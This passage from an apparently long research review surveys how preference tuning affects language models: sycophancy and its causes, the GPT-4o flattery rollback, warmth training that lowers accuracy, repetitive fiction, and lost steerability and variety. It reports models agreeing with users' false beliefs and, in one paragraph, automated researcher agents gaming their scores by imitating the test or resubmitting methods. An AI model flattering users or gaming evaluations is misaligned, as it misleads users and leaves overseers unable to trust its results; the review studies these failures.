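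The size of the change also depends on where the model starts. If the model agreed only 1% of the time before tuning, the same half-point advantage would raise that to less than 3%. Training therefore has little sycophancy to amplify when a model almost always gives the correct answer, whatever the user claims.

Real answers of each kind vary in score. Light tuning increases agreement only if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Strong tuning gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and one in ten scores 3. Corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3, but tuning at β = 0.5 still multiplies the odds of agreement by about 15 because it gives so much weight to the few agreeing answers that score 3.

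Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create it. Strong preferences count for more than mild ones, so a minority of comparisons in which raters firmly reject a false claim can outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine such pairs, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the reward model will favour corrections on average.

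The team tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, then collected 64 answers to each prompt that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. A version of the model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

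Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that if shared misconceptions are a large part of the cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. ChatGPT users do this when they press thumbs-up, whereas hired labellers often judge answers to other people's prompts.

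### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the model as overly flattering or agreeable and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI tunes its models on several reward signals, and this update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new signal and the other changes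 had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The automatic tests looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process didn't include a test for it.

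OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results and satisfied users. It released the update, mainly because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

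The trial couldn't have exposed the fault because, like the new reward, it measured whether users liked the answers. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. Its explanation of the cause is an early assessment, and it published no measurements of how much the thumbs signal contributed. The case therefore illustrates the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe but doesn't confirm it.

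### Training for warmth

A friendly style can reduce accuracy even when nobody rewards agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

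The team tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. They also varied what users said about their mood, their relationship with the model, the stakes and their beliefs. This produced 439,792 scored answers. On questions without these statements, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average.

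| Questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) both report a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, an original model said that he had killed himself in Berlin, while the warm version said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

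Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the rise in their errors, which still averaged 6.99 points after the team adjusted for length. Instructing the original models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

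The experiment shows that training a model for a quality users like can make it less accurate, even when the training examples are meant to preserve every fact. It doesn't show that human judges prefer warmth to truth, because the training used no ratings or comparisons by people. One possible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that people often show warmth by not contradicting each other, and the models learned this from pretraining text.

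Standard tests would not have shown most of the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and on school mathematics, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

### Better-trained and better-equipped judges

Hosking and colleagues recommend a selected pool of trained raters, or careful ways of combining several people's judgements. The study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggests that both help. A majority vote of several raters raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. When the team later repeated the test with the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, individual accuracy was 82.7%. But a majority vote wouldn't correct a shared preference for confident or agreeable text.

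Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker. It breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each and gives a verdict. The program does this 50 times per sentence, takes the most common verdict, and uses the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. It agreed with labels from especially careful human raters 87.7% of the time, more often than the crowdworkers did.

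Crowdworkers were still more accurate than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then tried to help people with the difficult sentences by showing them parts of the fact-checker's work. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters when the verdict was right, but worse when it was wrong. The only format that helped overall showed just the search results and selected quotations. Individual raters' accuracy then rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from raters who had this help.

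Practice probably accounts for part of that last gain. In the later round, the combined system reached 90.3% when raters had no help. Showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence made practised raters less accurate. A developer who gives raters an AI assistant would therefore need to keep checking whether it still helps.

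### Rewarding accuracy separately

Better judges are of limited use if their judgement of the facts is merged into a single preference. Developers can instead score accuracy and style separately, as the factuality-aware methods FLAME and F-DPO do. Results from Hosking and colleagues give some reason to think this could work. One model they tested, Cohere's Command 52B, sounded less assertive than others with the same quality rating, so improving quality doesn't have to make a model sound overconfident. They also found that raters who had just checked a text for specific errors gave those errors more weight in their overall score.

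Asking one person to score facts and writing separately may not be enough. The crowdworkers who marked off-topic texts as false had a separate box for relevance and clear instructions to judge each kind of error on its own. It would be safer to have a different rater or a fact-checking program check the facts, and have the first person judge only the writing.

Shapira and colleagues propose a similar separation for sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the Sydney example, the right penalty is half a point, which cancels the reward model's preference and leaves the model agreeing 20% of the time, as it did before tuning. They prove that, of all the ways to stop tuning from increasing sycophancy, this one changes the result of RLHF the least. They haven't tested the penalty in training, and it requires a program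 that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult when a model endorses a claim only by omission.

AI systems can now search for such remedies themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models. One was sycophancy, studied in a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on several tests and tried again. They weren't allowed to train on answers from a stronger model.

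For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

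The agents sometimes optimized the score instead of the behaviour. In 2.4% of 1,601 runs, monitoring caught them cheating, for example by building training data that imitated the test or by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The researchers excluded those runs. They also found that methods developed against only one test didn't carry over to others, so a developer would need several good tests for sycophancy before using this approach.

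The team rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores on three standard tests of general ability. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models had done about as well as the originals on two of these tests, one of knowledge and one of mathematics, so a training method that reduced sycophancy but damaged accuracy in conversation could pass the same check.

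## How uniform does tuned writing become?

Tuned models vary their answers less than base models do, and their stories reuse names and phrases far more often than human stories do. The size of the difference depends on what researchers measure, because two answers can express the same idea with few words in common, or have nearly identical wording except for a word that changes the meaning.

### Counting different answers

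Suppose a model writes a metaphor about time on four occasions. Three times it gives "Time is a river" and once "Time is a thief". The simplest measure of variety is the share of word sequences that are distinct. These four sentences contain 12 pairs of neighbouring words, of which only four are distinct, so the share is 33%.

Researchers compare meanings with an encoder, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1 and unrelated texts have one near 0. The distance between two texts is 1 minus their similarity. If an ideal encoder gave pairs with the same metaphor a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, three of the six possible pairs in the example would match, so the average distance would be 0.5.

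Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a third measure from ecology, where researchers calculate the effective number of species in a population. The similarities between *n* answers go into a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, and a program divides every entry by *n* and finds the grid's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

With the ideal encoder, each nonzero eigenvalue is the share of the answers that express one idea, here 3/4 and 1/4. The score is 1.75, so the four answers are about as varied as 1.75 completely different ones.

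| Four answers | Distinct word pairs | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river", four times | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| "Time is a river" three times, "Time is a thief" once | 33% | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| "Time is a" river, thief, candle, train | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| "Time is a river", "Hours flow like water", "Our days run downstream", "The years stream past" | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The last set repeats no pair of words but has only one idea, so a count of word pairs alone would rank it as the most varied. Average distance barely changes once variety is high. In a large sample, it is 0.5 for two equally common ideas, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight, while the Vendi score doubles each time.

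### One model, one prompt

Researchers also have to choose which answers to compare. Comparing several answers to one prompt shows whether a user who asks again will get anything new. Comparing answers to different prompts shows whether a model writes everything the same way, and comparing answers from different models shows whether switching to another product would give the user something different.

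Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of how SFT and RLHF affect variety (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2023). They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. They tested it on new Reddit posts and on news articles, which it hadn't been trained to summarise. GPT-4 judged each summary against a reference summary.

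The RLHF model beat the SFT model on both kinds of text. In a separate test of instruction-following, its advantage was largest on instructions with several steps, which differed most from the training examples. A small human evaluation gave less support for the result on news. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, but people preferred each model's 30% of the time.

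To measure variety, the team drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied, both in their word sequences and in their embeddings. A measure of how often they contradicted or implied one another showed no meaningful difference. When the team compared one summary from each post instead, the RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied.

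The reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety across posts. The team also had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. These summaries were about as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so.

Strengthening the KL penalty, which developers use partly to prevent mode collapse, didn't help either, because the summaries became worse and less varied. The loss of variety also appeared in another family of base models at several sizes, but not in early tests on instruction-following, where answers were longer. The team suspects that its measures, which suit single sentences, don't work well on long answers.

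### Different models, similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests with many possible good answers from real chatbot conversations, and chose 100 for their main test. They sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 from every model and reported detailed results for 25 models.

In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

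Something other than human feedback may have made the models alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of training data, or that text from one model may have entered another's training data. They couldn't check, because many developers keep those details private.

The similarity scores also need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to one prompt share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore measured pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about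 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggests.

Real embeddings therefore understate variety. If each pair of the metaphors river, thief, candle and train had a similarity of 0.7, their Vendi score would be 2.2 instead of 4.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the best-known example from the original study, in which Jiang and colleagues plotted answers to a request for a metaphor about time and saw two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river. Many other metaphors appeared, but mostly in answers that listed several. Among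 the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86.

The correction makes the answers to this prompt look more concentrated. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. No one knows how often people would choose a river in response to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but they didn't use the crowdworkers' answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

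Newer models still repeat themselves. Across the 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had found.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

When readers call a model's prose robotic, they often mean they have seen the same opening, character or phrase before. Character names are the easiest of these repetitions to count. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four small models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, using five versions of the request, none of which gave a subject. Of the 20,000 stories they collected, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words.

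| Word | Share of the models' stories | Uses per million words, models | Uses per million words, published novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 3,005 | 5.5 |
| keeper | 48.1% | 1,495 | 7.2 |
| Elias | 26.5% | 2,428 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 16.7% | 5,200 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 13.1% | 1,221 | 0.0 |

More than half of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The novels date from 2007 to 2021, and amateur stories from Reddit used the words about as rarely as the novels did. These figures probably overstate the repetition in a story that a user has described in detail, because a request with no subject leaves everything to the model's habits. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts but don't give figures for it.

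Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied stories in four languages from 20 models. With a plain prompt, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. Names drawn at random from a list of 14 would match about as often. The favourite names differed between models and languages, and letting a model reason before writing didn't make its choices more varied.

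Language models also repeat stock phrases. Mozo Quesada and colleagues list clichés such as "a shimmer of light", intensifiers such as "profoundly" and the construction "It's not X, it's Y". *Antislop* (2025) describes a program that finds such patterns by comparing a model's writing with human text. The program produces a different list for each model.

Repetition can also be measured without a list of suspect phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared two collections of about 8 million words each. The human collection contained 122,758 different words, and the model-written one contained 46,260. In the human text, 89% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 69% in the model's. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tuning, because they are with human writing rather than a base model's output.

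*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that when language models revised scientific prose, they used more commas and fewer brackets, and often removed references.

Readers also complain about unnecessary headings and bullet points, and about reflexive caveats. InstructGPT's answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin is an early example of such a caveat. The counts of names and phrases don't measure either habit, but the models tested in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged in only a minority of their answers.

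### How stories become flatter

A story can feel monotonous even without stock phrases. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in how stories move between topics, emotions and styles. They cut human stories short at four points and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue them: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023), writing workshops (230) and a website where anyone can publish (100).

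The team measured the distance between each sentence's embedding and the previous sentence's. Human writers may stay with one subject for several sentences and then jump, so the team measured this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the distances by their average. A second program labelled the main emotion in each sentence, and a third measured how much style varied from story to story. The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*.

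| Measure | Human continuation | Base model | Final tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of movement between topics | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

The tuned model's average distance from one sentence to the next was slightly larger than in human writing, but the distances varied less. Nearly all of the change had happened by the end of DPO.

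The tuned model also adapted less to the text it was continuing. The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the human collections, but by 3.3 points between the model's continuations of them. *New Yorker* stories changed most because they were furthest from the model's usual style.

Comparing one model with thousands of writers could exaggerate the loss of stylistic variety, since any single author's writing varies less than a crowd's. Li and colleagues therefore also compared five continuations of the same opening from each model. Variation among them fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to about 40% after DPO. The change of prompt may explain some of the first drop, because the base model received only the opening, while the tuned versions also received an instruction.

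Li and colleagues don't see these changes as good editing, even though the base model's stories were overwrought and erratic, because the tuned model fell well below the human level of emotion and moved furthest from *The New Yorker*, the most heavily edited collection. Their own tests on other models weaken the first argument. Tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma had conflict, surprise or curiosity in 33% to 39% of sentences, down from 55% to 68% in the base versions. These results were only slightly below the human figure of 41%, while Olmo fell to about 20%.

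### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) identifies a particular reward as the source of its models' habit of putting goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not very concerned until GPT-5.4, when the habit grew much stronger.

ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its answers mentioned them about 78 times as often as other answers did. OpenAI checked the reward it had designed to encourage this personality. In 76.2% of the data sets it examined, the reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without those words.

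The training applied this reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins also rose without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI believes the habit spread further when it reused the model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It searched GPT-5.5's training examples and found many with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as habitual words.

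OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding tool. The case shows how a preference in one small part of training can change a model's wording everywhere. A preference for a common sentence pattern would be much harder to notice than one for goblins. The case isn't evidence about what labellers like, because the reward was for a playful style and OpenAI doesn't mention human raters.

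### Can a prompt still change the answer?

A uniform default matters less if users can ask for something else and get it. An assistant that suggests recipes with meat can still help a vegan if it changes the recipe when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) call this ability steerability, and in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* they tested whether training can damage it.

They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite sides of a cultural value. One was whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of one value at a time, then told each model to answer first from one side and then from the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

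With SFT, models given no instructions soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. As training continued, they became worse at taking the other side when told to, until some chose the trained answer whatever the instruction. DPO and RLHF had the same effect in the models tested, and weaker KL penalties made it worse. The models also became less able to take the other side on questions about work and family, which the team had kept out of the training. This happened later when models answered in their own words, and some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

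Dierking and colleagues showed the models a description of one side and asked which of the two answers matched it. The models lost this ability at about the same rate as they lost steerability, so they mostly weren't refusing to be steered. When the team retrained the Llama models on these matching questions, both abilities rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The matching questions were worded similarly to the steering instructions, which may explain part of the recovery.

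This training was deliberately one-sided, while commercial post-training mixes many goals, so the experiment shows that models can lose steerability but not how much ChatGPT or Claude has lost. For released models, Dierking and colleagues cite some evidence from a study by Sorensen and colleagues, in which instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a broad range of tasks.

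### What readers notice and programs miss

For *Echoes in AI* (2025), GPT-4 continued a very short story by Franz Kafka 100 times. Counting words can show that "bakery" keeps appearing in the continuations, but not that the same plot event keeps happening in different words. Any one continuation may seem inventive, and the repetition becomes obvious only to someone who reads several. A reader who asks for a single story may never notice that Elias is a stock character.

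Embeddings come closer to measuring meaning, but only roughly. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Tevet and Berant, where an embedding-based measure was the best automatic test of variety in content but did worse than human raters. It did even worse on texts chosen so that variety in wording did not indicate variety in content. Language models can judge variety instead, but they prefer text that resembles their own.

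Nobody has established how far these scores must fall before a reader notices. Kirk and colleagues measured variety only with automated metrics, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether readers find the flattened stories duller. Li and colleagues also warn that their encoders were trained mostly on web text, which may exaggerate the distance between a model's prose and literary fiction.

The measures also do not account for quality, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score with a separate test of quality. Four strings of random words would share no word pairs and have little similarity in meaning, so they would score well in every column of the table of metaphors. A base model that goes off topic also gains variety this way, which may explain some of the sixfold spread of style in Olmo's base version.

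## How much of the lost variety was only error?

A base model that solves a sum half the time and gives a different wrong number on each other attempt scores well for variety. Training that removes the wrong numbers lowers the score without removing anything users would want. Most measures of uniformity in tuned writing don't separate this harmless loss from the loss of good answers. Researchers who have tried to separate the two disagree about how much of the lost variety was error.

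### The view that tuning filters and pools

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuning removes unhelpful answers and combines the useful ones into a single longer answer. They tested the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 434 questions about disputed topics and 50 open requests, such as naming the greatest woman in history. On the disputed topics, the chat model's answers to the same question were about twice as similar to one another in wording as the base model's (0.36 against 0.17, where 1 means the same set of words). The chat model's answers also averaged 412 words against 37, and GPT-4 rated them 4.78 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 2.21.

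Suppose a base model answers "yes" three times and "no" twice, while its chat version sets out both sides every time. The chat answers are more uniform, but someone who asks only once learns more from them. Lake and colleagues found that most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model shifted markedly towards presenting both. They describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which a range of views appears across many answers, to Overton pluralism, in which the range appears within a single answer.

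They then looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. They used GPT-4 to judge how fully a chat answer covered each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. The base answers with the most content missing from the chat answer tended to be the unhelpful ones.

The team also tested whether tuning had added anything. It showed the base model some example answers and a summary of what the chat model had written. The best of five base answers was then about as close to a chat answer as two chat answers are to each other (0.33 against 0.34 on the open requests). The summary supplied much of the content, but the result fits the idea that tuning mostly selects from what a base model can already write.

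Recent models also combine different views in a single answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities? (2026)* examined models' written explanations of clinical dilemmas and found that the models mentioned most of the values on both sides (average coverage of 0.86 out of 1), though they tended to give more space to the side they chose.

### The view that good answers disappear too

Pooling answers works for advice and disputed questions, but a short story about a lighthouse keeper needs one plot and one name for the keeper. Even metaphors are hard to pool. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models that offered only one metaphor for time usually chose a river.

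Tuning may also remove useful variety from factual answers. On TruthfulQA, Liu counted an average of 9.26 different answers in ten from the base version of Qwen3-14B and 3.58 from the tuned version. Liu read some of the base model's answers and judged that they reflected real variety in what the model knew, which tuning had suppressed in favour of safe replies. But those answers could still be false, because TruthfulQA's questions tend to draw false answers. Measuring how much good variety was lost would require marking each answer right or wrong and comparing the variety among the right ones.

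### Two ways of training Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this with 13 versions of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. They gave each version 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics and stories. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and they drew 16 answers to each prompt. Their main measure was the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which reflects differences in meaning.

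Two lines of training start from the same base model and go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Think line produces a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million worked examples from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly. It takes the Think model after SFT and trains it on another 2.2 million examples, which omit the reasoning and come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Six other versions, which the Allen Institute calls RL-Zero, skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

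The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks. The team deleted the Think model's reasoning before measuring variety, so the figures compare only final answers.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

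The −38% for Instruct is measured against the base model. That line began with a model that had already lost 62% of its variety, so its own round of SFT raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. DPO then removed nearly all of that gain. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect when variety disappears more than how much is left at the end. We can't tell from this study which difference in the data mattered, because it has only two full lines and their data differ in both format and sources.

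The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all of their variety, but also most of their errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model.

All 13 versions have 7 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Other models wrote most of the data used to tune these versions, including the answers in the preference pairs. The study is therefore a good test of modern post-training but weaker evidence of how human judgement affects a model.

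### Variety among the right answers

On the six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers to a prompt and then among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, variety among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. So about 70% of the loss remains when errors are excluded, and the team calls this part genuine narrowing. The other 30% or so came from the reduction in wrong answers.

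The first column of figures below gives the shares the paper reports. The second shows the same division applied to the paper's scores for the two final models.

| Task | Genuine narrowing, as reported | From the final models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 83.4% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% | 62–65% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct only) |

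The 38% for MBPP looks like a slip, because on the paper's own scores it is roughly the share of the lost variety that came from removing errors, not the share that was genuine. A comparison of program structure also suggests that much of the loss on MBPP was genuine. The average difference between two working MBPP programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval it barely changed.

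The HumanEval figure is based on little data, though. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, so its correct answers come from about 23 problems, probably easy ones with little room for different solutions.

The instruction-following figure may be too high. IFEval checks whether an answer obeys a formal constraint, such as a word count, so a rambling answer of the right length passes. Base models also tend to keep writing after they have answered. If Olmo's base model did this, the extra text would register in the embeddings as variety among correct answers, and its removal would look like a real loss of variety.

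The base model's correct answers to GSM8K math problems varied little to begin with. Their Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers, was 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the Think model. On instruction-following, where a prompt has many good answers, the score fell from 3.2 to between 2.1 and 2.3.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think model skip its reasoning. Its first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points, and its answers stayed as uniform as before. On summaries of Reddit posts, variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, although Karouzos and colleagues write that it did not recover on any task. The share of the model's summaries that a language model judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5%, so the recovered variety seems to have been mostly bad summaries.

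### More reliable, with few new answers

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model gets a question right with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that is right only 20% of the time has a pass@16 of 97%. Pass@16 therefore measures whether a model can find a correct answer at all, and first-attempt accuracy whether a user can rely on the model. The table gives both for Olmo 3, and the result of a majority vote, which takes the most common of the 16 answers.

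| Questions | Version | First attempt | Majority vote | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 56% | 80.4% | 94.8% |
| GSM8K | Instruct | 80% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| GSM8K | Think | 93% | 93.4% | 94–97% |
| TruthfulQA | Base | 10.0% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Instruct | 8.1% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Think | 8.6% | 6.9% | 19.3% |

On GSM8K, every version had a pass@16 between 94% and 97%. The base model could already solve nearly all the problems some of the time, and tuning made it solve them at the first attempt. This is a very large gain for someone who asks once, but almost no gain for someone who can check 16 answers and keep a correct one. On geometry problems, however, pass@16 rose from 50% to about 60%, so the tuned model solved some problems that the base model had missed in 16 attempts.

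Sixteen attempts may also be too few to show what a base model can do. *Primitives and Paths (2026)* notes that base models often catch up with versions tuned by reinforcement learning when both get many attempts. In *Beyond the Best Guess (2026)*, Qwen2.5 models overtook their tuned versions on GSM8K at large *k*. When that happens, tuning has made some solvable problems harder for the model, which is a loss of good answers. Lucky guesses can blur the comparison, however, because random guessing on a question with four options has a pass@16 of 99%.

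Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model lose solutions. In *AuXSpec (2026)*, a model learned to write formal specifications of what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 96.3% of them after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7% for the SFT version it started from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training (2026)* suggests that the order of training matters. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both its first attempts and its pass@32 on GSM8K, while the same training after SFT only made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

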